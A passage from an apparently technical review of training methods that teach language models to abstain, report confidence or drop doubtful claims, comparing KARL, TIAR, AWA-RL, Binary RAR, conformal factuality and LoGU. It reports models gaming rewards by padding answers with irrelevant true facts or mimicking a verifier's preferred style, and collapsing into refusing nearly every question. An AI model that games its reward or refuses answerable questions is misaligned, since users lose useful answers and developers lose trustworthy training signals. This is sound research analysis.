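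Che and colleagues also have to explain why TruthRL and *TIAR*, which both use ternary rewards, did not collapse. Both use a penalty of 1, and at that value group normalisation doesn't change the threshold. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that answering everything didn't lose points. This fits Llama on CRAG with documents, which got about 60% right when it had no incentive to abstain. It fits Qwen without documents less well, because Qwen was right on only 23% of questions before training, averaged over four test sets, but still answered about a third of them afterwards.

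Che and colleagues correctly add that a rising reward isn't evidence of success, because it can be a sign of collapse. But TruthRL also reports the shares of correct answers and abstentions, which show that the models kept answering. However, a penalty of 1 doesn't always prevent collapse, because Llama collapsed with that penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment with small batches.

### Changing the reward as the model learns

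Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, uses the eight samples in each group to judge whether the model can answer a question. If at least one sample is correct, correct answers score 1, and errors and abstentions both score −1. If none is correct, abstentions score 1 and errors score −1.

The method has no stated threshold, but the reward implies one. Suppose the other seven samples are all answers. Abstaining then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁷, so its average reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is higher when

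p > (1 − p)⁷

or when p is above about 0.2. With groups of four the threshold would be about 0.32, and with groups of 16 about 0.13. In the experiments, groups of four did lead to more abstention than groups of eight (57% against 41%), but groups of 16 made little difference (42%).

This reward can't get a model to answer again once it has stopped. If seven of a group's eight samples are abstentions, only one is an attempt, so a question the model could answer may look impossible. With GRPO, the threshold in such groups is again 0.5. KARL also still rewards abstentions in groups that contain only errors and abstentions, and those groups started the collapse.

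Training in two stages reduces this risk. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect on training. The other half use the KARL reward, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward. The table gives results on Natural Questions.

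| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Same, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Same, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Same, KARL reward in both stages, no binary reward | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, KARL's first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Same, full KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
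| Same, full KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Without the binary reward in the first stage, KARL does about as well as the ternary reward, so most of its advantage comes from the order of training. But when all the questions in the first stage used the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again in the second stage, because its samples contained no abstentions to reward. Training only on easy questions had a similar result, with 0.5% abstentions and 51% errors.

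When trained with KARL instead of the ternary reward, Llama gave about 8 more correct answers and 5 more errors per 100 questions. Qwen gave 14 more correct answers but 19 more errors. If one error cancels out one correct answer, KARL is slightly better for Llama and worse for Qwen. The researchers' reliability score is higher with KARL for both models, but that score is zero both for a model that always abstains and for one that is always wrong.

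The evaluation also counts some partial answers as full abstentions. When asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science is, the model trained with the ternary reward described what the database covers and said it didn't know the specific type. The researchers counted this as an abstention because it contained "I don't know".

TIAR changes the reward more gradually. With the ternary reward, answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0. TIAR estimates p from the answers in the group and, in its basic form, pays 1 − 2p for an abstention. Answering is then better when

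2p − 1 > 1 − 2p

which again means p above 0.5. The threshold stays the same, but the difference between the two rewards doubles. For p at 0.7, answering earns 0.4 and abstaining earns −0.4 instead of 0.

Changing the reward in this way also changes the group's mean and standard deviation. On hard questions, this change weakens the push towards the rare correct answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points compared with the ternary reward. The final version of TIAR therefore calculates GRPO's advantages from the ternary reward and then adds 1 − 2p to the abstentions' advantages. The added term has the same sign as the original push on abstentions, so the threshold is still 0.5.

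Doubling the margin can't remove the first condition for collapse. If answering everything loses points on average under the ternary reward, then under TIAR's basic reward it loses twice as much relative to abstaining. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, TIAR's final version raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, which strengthens the push toward abstention that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. The final version discourages abstentions more strongly when most answers in a group are right, but if all eight responses are abstentions, it has no answers from which to estimate p and makes no adjustment.

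The evidence that TIAR improves abstention is weak. The researchers trained each model for 20 updates on 656 questions, and each result comes from a single run. On AbstentionBench, Llama had a higher abstention F1 (the harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall) with TIAR than with the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, close to what chance would produce. According to the abstract, TIAR had the best scores in five of six categories, but in the detailed results, which give one dataset per category, it had the highest score outright in only one category for Llama and two for Qwen3 8B.

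### Using an earlier estimate of ability

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent, which looks up information in several steps before it answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. When they added a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. Without that reward, the same kind of training produced a model that answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

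By the usual formula, a reward of 0.05 should make abstaining worthwhile only when p is below 0.05. Group normalisation may explain the difference. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is again plus or minus √7, so the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.5. An untrained agent probably also fails most of its searches, so early groups would contain many errors and few correct answers. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples of searching, it did not collapse even with an abstention reward of 0.8.

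Their method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), sets the reward separately for each question. They first estimate p using a version of the model trained without an abstention reward, and treat estimates below 0.05 as 0.05. An abstention then earns

1 − p^γ

where γ is a number that they call the courage factor. Answering earns p on average, so the threshold is the value at which p + p^γ = 1. With γ at 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the margin between answering and abstaining is twice as large as with a fixed reward of 0.5. With γ at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.38, and with the researchers' preferred value of 0.2 it is about 0.25. AWA-RL therefore keeps the threshold at 0.5 only when γ is 1. The paper gives the average reward for answering as p^γ, but a correct answer still earns 1, so the average is p.

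A second adjustment applies to the whole batch. If the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, the reward for each abstention falls, reaching −1 if it abstains on every question. If it abstains less often than predicted, the reward rises. Suppose the expected abstention rate is 30% and the base reward for a question is 0.4. If the actual rate rises to 65%, the reward falls to −0.3, and even a wrong answer earns more than an abstention. The thresholds above therefore apply only when the abstention rate is as expected, and a justified abstention can lose its reward because the model abstained too often on other questions.

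The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require several facts. Each cell lists the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Without prior fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.3 / 49.0 / 1.7 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 / 7.9 / 92.1 | 48.8 / 27.3 / 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 0.25 | 45.9 / 29.5 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |
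| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 32.2 / 31.8 / 36.0 | 45.8 / 15.9 / 38.3 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 43.8 / 14.1 / 42.1 |

After fine-tuning, AWA-RL with γ at 0.2 reduced errors by about 16 per 100 questions and correct answers by about 2. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced errors by about as much but correct answers by 6. Without fine-tuning, AWA-RL prevented the collapse into constant refusal, though with γ at 1 the model still gave far fewer correct answers than with no abstention reward.

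The batch adjustment probably did much to prevent collapse, because the base reward can be higher than the fixed reward of 0.05 that led to constant refusal. With γ at 0.2, the base reward is about 0.13 for a question with p at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of task, and the best γ may differ for other models and tasks.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

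Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the developer withholds answers with low confidence only once the model is in use. The reward for the report is the Brier score,

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that the model gets the highest average score by reporting its true probability of being right. For an answer with p at 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, reporting 1 earns 0.70 and reporting 0 earns 0.30.

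A small increase in c changes the average score at the rate 2(p − c). This rate has no q(1 − q) factor because the model always answers. If the model reports 0 when p is 0.7, this rate is 1.4, so the model doesn't get stuck at zero confidence the way the abstaining model gets stuck never answering.

But the Brier score alone would encourage wrong answers. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 receives an average reward of 0.76. If it deliberately answered wrong and reported 0, it would receive 1. The reward therefore needs a bonus for correct answers. If the bonus is α and the model accurately reports its probability p of being correct, the average reward changes at the rate α − 1 + 2p as p increases. This rate is positive for every p only if α is above 1. Che and colleagues use 2.

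Damani and colleagues introduced a similar reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) as part of RLCR, the method described in the previous section. RLCR's reward for a correct answer is equivalent to setting α = 1. It rewards higher accuracy everywhere except at exactly p = 0, where the slope is zero, so a model that always fails a question gets no training signal to improve on it. Damani and colleagues proved that the best policy under their reward is both accurate and calibrated. Che and colleagues explain why training can reach that policy when it would fail with an abstention reward.

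They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with the confidence report on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage, the share of answers with confidence above the 0.82 threshold, rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

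The 1.5B model initially answered 47% of the questions that it got right more than 90% of the time, so its reported confidence was far too low for many of them. Calibration near the threshold matters a lot when the threshold is high. This is also why RLCR withheld so many correct answers on MATH at the highest penalty in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison.

The confidence reports in Che and colleagues' experiments also came from a small added component that read the model's internal state before it answered. A model that states its confidence in words might behave differently, and they cite evidence that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right. They limit their claims to answers a program can check. If a language model grades the answers and sometimes accepts hedged ones as correct, the scoring rule is no longer exactly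 proper, and the confidence reports may settle at the wrong values.

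## How can a reward act on the parts of a long answer?

The rewards in the last two sections give one score to one short answer. A biography contains several claims, and a developer can score each of them separately. Suppose that every true claim about the artist earns 1 point, every false claim costs 3, and a claim the model leaves out earns nothing. The expected scores are then:

- profession: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8
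- birthplace: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6
- studies in Paris: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2
- national prize: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4

If the model states all four claims, its expected score is −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for saying nothing. Its expected score is highest, at 1.4, when it states only the first two.

In general, if a true claim earns b and a false one costs c, Chow's rule is to include a claim when its probability p of being true satisfies

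p > c/(b + c)

In the example, the threshold is 0.75. The rule holds even if the claims depend on each other, because expected scores add up. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and also bounds the loss from a poor estimate. If the model's estimate of p is off by at most ε, a wrong decision about a claim lowers the expected score by at most (b + c)ε. With the scores above, an estimate off by 0.1 can lower the expected score by at most 0.4 points per claim.

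### Why correctness alone is a poor reward

Few researchers use this simple sum. The table shows the expected value of four possible rewards for the artist's biography, assuming that the claims are independent and that a complete answer has four facts. The last column gives the probability that the biography contains no error.

| Claims stated | +1 or −3 per claim | Correctness | F1 | No errors at all |
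|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Profession, birthplace, Paris | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Profession, birthplace | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Profession | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

As in the first section, correctness is highest when the model states only its surest claim. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than 50, although both answers would be 100% correct.

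Their own experiment had a different problem. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and checked its answers with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each one. When they rewarded only correctness, the model stated more supported claims than before. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

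An extra claim raises the expected share of correct claims in an answer if it is more likely to be correct than the average claim already there. This model started at 45% correct, so almost any safe fact would raise that figure, relevant or not. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

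Their full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number of supported ones. The first term measures correctness and the second measures detail. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | Correct | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
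|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Correctness | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Correctness, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Correctness, judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The detail term on its own made the padding worse, since it rewards any correct fact. The version with the judge and without the detail term became the main model. A completeness term has to measure whether the answer contains the information needed to answer the question, which is harder than counting facts.

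One option is to compare the answer with a list of wanted items. If the reward depends only on how many of these items the answer covers, a model can score highly while adding a lot of poor material. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this problem with FORK, a method that also measures the share of the answer's parts that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two measures.

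A harmonic mean also implies a threshold. If correctness has weight w and completeness has weight 1 − w, an extra claim that the question calls for raises the mean M when

p > w × M

With equal weights, M is the F1 score, which can't exceed 1, so the threshold is never above 0.5. An F1 reward therefore never favours leaving out a wanted claim that is more likely true than false. As the first section showed, it even favours stating the artist's prize. With w at 0.8, however, the best biography includes Paris but not the prize.

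*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds separate reward terms for completeness, correctness on a checklist, and the truth of claims outside the checklist. The checklist contains facts already within the base model's knowledge, much as in the more lenient of HALT's two measures of completeness.

### One score for the whole answer, or one for each part

When a whole biography gets a single score, training applies that score to every claim in it. Suppose one sampled biography has three true claims, including the birthplace, and a false claim about a prize, for a total of 0. Another has only the profession and birthplace, for a total of 2. GRPO then makes the birthplace less likely because of the first biography and more likely because of the second. Over many samples, false claims should get the lowest average score, but the signal for each claim is noisy.

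*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued early on against giving a long text a single score. Such a score carries little information, and people find it hard to compare two long answers that each have several kinds of fault. The paper proposes having annotators mark the location and type of each error and using those marks in training.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on questions about financial documents. On average, 2.8% of the tokens in an answer by Qwen3 8B were wrong, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error. An all-or-nothing score would be the same for an answer with one wrong figure as for an answer with many.

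In their method, a language model extracts the claims from each answer, checks them against the supplied document and marks the words responsible for each error. If an answer says that revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024 and only the percentage is wrong, the method marks only "11.4%". Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets

number of wrong tokens / number of supported tokens

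and all other tokens get 0. With 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1, so the positive and negative amounts cancel out. If an answer has no errors, all its tokens get 0, so the model gains nothing by padding it.

The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on the financial questions. Information kept is relative to the original model's answer.

| Training | Answers without an error | Information kept |
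|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.6% | 100% |
| One score, all-or-nothing | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| One score, share of claims correct | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| BALTO, penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO, nothing for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| BALTO, fixed +1 for supported tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% |

Scoring by token did little to increase the share of error-free answers here, but it preserved more information than the single scores did. The last two rows show why the balance between rewards and penalties matters. With penalties alone, the model said less and still made more errors. When every supported token earned a fixed reward, the model kept most of the information but also most of the errors.

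A fixed reward of 0.3 should have made the model more cautious than a fixed reward of 1, because it raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.77. But the lower reward led to more answers with errors on two of the three test sets, so the threshold formula doesn't predict these models' behaviour well.

Li and colleagues calculate an overall score by multiplying the share of answers without an error by the share of information kept. BALTO scores higher than every other training method they tested, but on two of the three test sets, the original Qwen3 4B scores higher than any trained version. On the financial questions, BALTO raised the share of answers without an error from 57.1% to 88.7% but kept only 42.1% of the information, so the overall score fell from 57.1 to 37.3.

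Some methods also grade the reasoning before the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the reasoning into sentences, checks whether the evidence supports each one, and adds the average result to the reward for a correct final answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that grading every claim in the reasoning helped when the model had a document to work from but hurt on open questions. They suspect that the grader marked tentative ideas as false claims even though the model later corrected them. If so, this grading penalizes a model for considering a doubtful claim as well as for stating it.

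### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

Preference training can use claim-level checks without a reward during training. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), the source of the FactTune baseline in HALT's experiments, sampled several answers to each prompt and scored how truthful each one was. It then marked the more truthful answer in each pair as preferred and trained on the pairs with DPO. Ten answers to a prompt give 45 pairs, minus any ties. One version scores the claims against a reference, and the other uses the model's own confidence instead.

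A preference pair still compares whole answers. If a biography with three true claims and one false one is preferred to a biography with two true and two false, DPO also makes the false claim in the preferred answer more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks every sentence so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem, pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one, and corrects them by labeling each answer as factual or not.

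Training on preference pairs can also make a model brief, since the more accurate answer is often the shorter one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. DPO on these pairs reached 67.8% correctness, almost the same as their main GRPO model's, and the number of supported claims rose slightly from 23.5 to 25.7. But the judge preferred this model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time, so matching the lengths did not preserve quality.

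### Binary RAR and the case for all-or-nothing scoring

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) deliberately scores the answer as a whole rather than its parts. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a check finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of documents, and 0 if it finds any.

The researchers took training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt they saved up to ten web pages from a Google search, and they dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer. Another model, Qwen3 32B, then checks the whole answer at once for contradictions with those passages. It is instructed not to treat omissions as errors and to accept claims that the passages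 don't mention, so an invented detail can pass.

The score is all-or-nothing mainly because a model can exploit partial credit. When the researchers rewarded the share of supported claims, the model learned to make trivially true general statements or add correct but unrequested facts. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier also failed, because the model learned to write in the style that the verifier scored highly. Checking the answer in one pass also avoids errors in splitting it into claims, and it made training two to four times faster.

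On its own, this reward favours saying nothing, because every doubtful claim lowers the chance of earning the point (see the last column of the first table). Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL term to preserve detail. All answers without errors earn the same reward, so in theory the KL term keeps a long one as likely, relative to a short one, as it was before training.

This protection works only if the model can tell which answers are free of errors. In the artist example, the model can't tell whether Paris is correct, and adding it lowers the expected reward from about 0.86 to 0.60. With β at 0.001, the earlier formula for abstentions implies that this difference would multiply the odds in favour of the shorter biography by about e^256. In one of the paper's experiments, a β of 0.001 did lead to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers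 also stopped training early if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

With those safeguards, training Qwen3 8B cut the share of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8% in biographies and from 47.6% to 29.2% on questions about a wider range of subjects. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Training therefore removed about 16 false claims per biography and left about 5. With a penalty of 3 per error, the average biography would still score −6.4, and the user would be better off with no biography at all.

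A comparison run rewarded the share of supported claims. With this reward, 40.6% of the 8B model's claims were false, averaged over the two kinds of long answer, which is nearly as low as the 37.5% with Binary RAR. The difference was larger for Qwen3 4B (46.9% against 37.7%). Binary RAR had a clearer advantage in general quality. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges replies to ordinary requests, the 8B model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR and to 42.2 with the other reward. The comparison run stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 because its quality was already falling.

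Binary RAR also taught the model to abstain on short questions from PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, but the original model rarely did.

| Questions and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
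| PopQA, Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, original | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, Binary RAR | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Per 100 questions, the model made 44 fewer errors and gave about 2 fewer correct answers on PopQA, and made 22 fewer errors and gave about 5 fewer correct answers on GPQA. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so it had not lost the knowledge. This is a much better trade-off than most of the ternary rewards achieved, even though Binary RAR gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. But on PopQA, 60% of the answers the model gives are still wrong.

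### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues' method, calibration-aware generation, makes the choice about each part visible. It trains a model to label every step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then to write an answer that relies only on the reliable steps. The model can still consider the artist's prize while it reasons, as long as it leaves it out of the biography.

To make the training data, the researchers let the model reason and answer as usual. They split each reasoning step into claims, checked the claims with VeriScore, and labelled the step reliable if the share of supported claims exceeded a threshold. GPT-5 then revised the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revisions raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%.

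The model then learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the revised answer through supervised fine-tuning, as in HALT. In a second stage, smaller models write their own answers and a larger trained model corrects their probabilities token by token. Neither stage uses a reward. The researchers derive the c/(b + c) rule to justify a threshold, but they choose the threshold's value by testing several, so it does not reflect a stated penalty for errors.

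The table gives averages over five test sets. The 4B and 8B models went through both stages and the 14B model only the first.

| Model | Correctness | Completeness | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% → 65.0% | 75.0% → 73.1% | −56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% | −63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | −61% |

Surprisingly, answers can lose about 60% of their length but little of their completeness. Some of the lost text was probably padding. The completeness measure may also understate the loss, because it counts supported claims only up to a fixed number for each test set. An answer with twice that many supported claims could lose half of them and still get the full score.

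The researchers also tested the revised answers and the labels separately. With the revised answers but no labels, the 14B model kept about 40% of its gain in F1, so much of the benefit came from imitating cleaner answers. With the labels but the original answers, it lost almost the whole gain. The researchers then switched some labels at random. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter, so the labels do affect what the model includes.

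Training Qwen3 8B to abstain from whole questions lowered its average F1 from 65.6 to 30.2, because refusals discarded correct claims along with incorrect ones. This result supports answering in part.

Luo and colleagues also ran Binary RAR, with much weaker results. The share of correct claims in Qwen3 8B's biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8% to 54.2% for the same model. The reward for supported claims did no better. Different prompts, graders or stopping points might explain the gap, and researchers testing a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline carefully. Still, a developer can't assume that the original gains will carry over to a new setup.

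### What the gains cost in detail

Wang and colleagues combine an all-or-nothing score with a small penalty for lack of detail. An answer scores 1 if a grader finds support for every claim, and loses up to 0.2 if it contains little information. An answer without errors therefore scores 1 if it is detailed and 0.8 if it is bare, but a detailed answer with a single error scores 0. The incentive to say more is weak. After training, Qwen3 4B refused about 30% of the requests for biographies.

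The table shows their results alongside those of the two other reward methods that report numbers of claims. The graders differ, so results can be compared only within a row, before and after training.

| Training and model | Questions | Claims that are correct | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3 8B | Biographies | 23.8% → 54.2% | 8.8 → 8.6 | 30.0 → 13.6 |
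| Correctness and judge, Llama 3.1 8B | Six test sets | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 45.6 → 39.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 16.6 → 8.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | LongFact | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 22.6 → 14.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Supplied documents | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 8.5 → 4.2 |

In the first three rows, the original model got fewer than half of its claims right. Training removed many errors and kept or increased the number of correct claims. In the last two rows, the original model already got more than 80% of its claims right, and the same training removed about three correct claims for every error it removed. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does more than about three times as much harm as a correct claim does good.

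## Should an uncertain part be deleted, marked or made less specific?

Most of the methods so far delete a doubtful claim or stop before it. A developer can also keep part of the claim, marked as uncertain or made less specific. Suppose the model's draft about the artist says she was born on 14 March 1921. The model has a 30% chance of being right about the day, 60% about the year and 95% about the decade. With a threshold of 80%, it shouldn't state the full date as a fact.

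| Treatment | What the reader receives | What the reader learns about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | "She was a sculptor from Portugal." | Nothing, not even that a date is missing |
| Marked, date withheld | "She was a sculptor from Portugal. I am not sure when she was born." | The model doesn't know it |
| Marked, date given | "She was a sculptor from Portugal, and may have been born on 14 March 1921." | A date that is probably wrong, with a warning |
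| Less specific | "She was a sculptor from Portugal, born in the 1920s." | The decade, but not why the answer stops there |

Conformal factuality deletes uncertain claims, Selective Abstraction makes them less specific, and LoGU trains the model to mark them. The first two methods edit a finished answer, so they also work with models that a developer can't retrain.

### Deleting claims below a calibrated cut-off

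Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete claims to give a statistical guarantee about what remains. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. Their program then samples five more answers to the same question, and GPT-4 counts how many of them contain each claim. An invented date is likely to change from answer to answer, so it should score lower than one the model has learned. The program deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text.

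The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a collection of answers in which people have labelled each claim as right or wrong. For each of these n answers, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every wrong claim. It sorts the n values from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of answers that may contain an error. With 50 labelled answers and α at 0.2, this gives 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the program uses the 41st value. A new question of the same kind also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the labelled ones. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st value is 41/51, or about 80.4%, and in that case every claim left in the answer is right.

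The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but with random scores the program would have to delete many more correct claims to remove the wrong ones. With 50 labelled answers, the strictest possible target is about 98%, because α can't be below 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee is strict in that a single wrong claim makes the whole answer count as a failure, as in Binary RAR, but it is weak in three other ways. It is an average over questions, so a system could make errors in 40% of its biographies of obscure artists and almost none in those of famous ones and still meet a target of 80% error-free answers. It is also an average over calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on random halves of their 50 labelled answers, the share of error-free answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who aims for 80% with one such set could easily get 71%.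 Finally, an empty answer meets the guarantee, because it has no wrong claims.

In their experiments, though, the edited answers kept much of the original content. For biographies, the share of answers without an error rose from about 25% to about 80%, and around half of the claims remained. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points, and a quarter of the claims were lost. For competition mathematics, it rose by a similar amount, and about a tenth of the claims were lost.

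In one published example, GPT-4's original answer about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gives his date and place of birth and says he was nominated three times for a literary award. The edited version leaves out all three details and reads as a complete short biography.

Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains, as another example shows. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name, including a politician and an American football player, and noted that it was unclear which one the user meant. The edited answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. Everything in it may be true, but a user asking about the football player would no longer learn that there is more than one John Estes.

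### When the guarantee fails

The calculation assumes that new questions and answers resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this assumption on models that answer from supplied documents. They took the cut-off from Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied it to answers written by Qwen3 4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large in mathematics. A developer who switches models may therefore need to label a new set of answers.

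The researchers also replaced some correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without an error dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought that share back to the target, but it raised the cut-off so far that many more answers came out empty. To do this, a developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

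Even without these changes, high targets produced many empty or nearly empty answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore report how many answers keep at least one claim and how often the edited answer still contains enough to answer the question.

A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement can also score claims. It did as well as language models that rated their own confidence, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it needs a document to check against, so it can't help when a language model answers from memory.

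Deleting uncertain claims also works only if each claim can be judged separately. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which extends the approach to reasoning, notes that Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as factual if each of its claims is factual. That works for the artist's biography but not for a proof, where later steps may depend on a deleted one.

### Training a model to mark its doubts

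*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with how models express doubt in long answers. In suppression, the model states a doubtful claim as plainly as a certain one. In misalignment, the model expresses doubt in the wrong place. It may say that it is unsure of the artist's profession, which it knows, or that it knows little about her early life, without telling the reader which details to distrust.

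The training data starts from the model's own answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them against retrieved text. It rewrites the false claims as notices of uncertainty, using ten patterns, so "born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when [she] was born." It leaves the true claims as they are and joins them with the notices into a fluent answer. The notice omits the doubtful date, whereas HALT's marking variant keeps the doubtful step after a label.

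A limit keeps notices from making up too much of the answer. If they may make up at most 20% of the claims and the answer has 12 true ones, GPT-4o rewrites at most three false claims as notices. The paper defines the finished answer as the true claims plus the notices, so any other false claims are removed without a notice. Training on these answers therefore teaches a model to delete some claims as well as mark others.

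The researchers also make bad answers on purpose by having GPT-4o rewrite the true claims as notices of uncertainty and leave the false ones still stated as fact.

Training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on the good answers first teaches the model to express doubt at all. DPO then teaches it where to do so, using pairs in which the good answer is preferred to the original or the original to the bad one. A model trained only with DPO failed to express uncertainty effectively.

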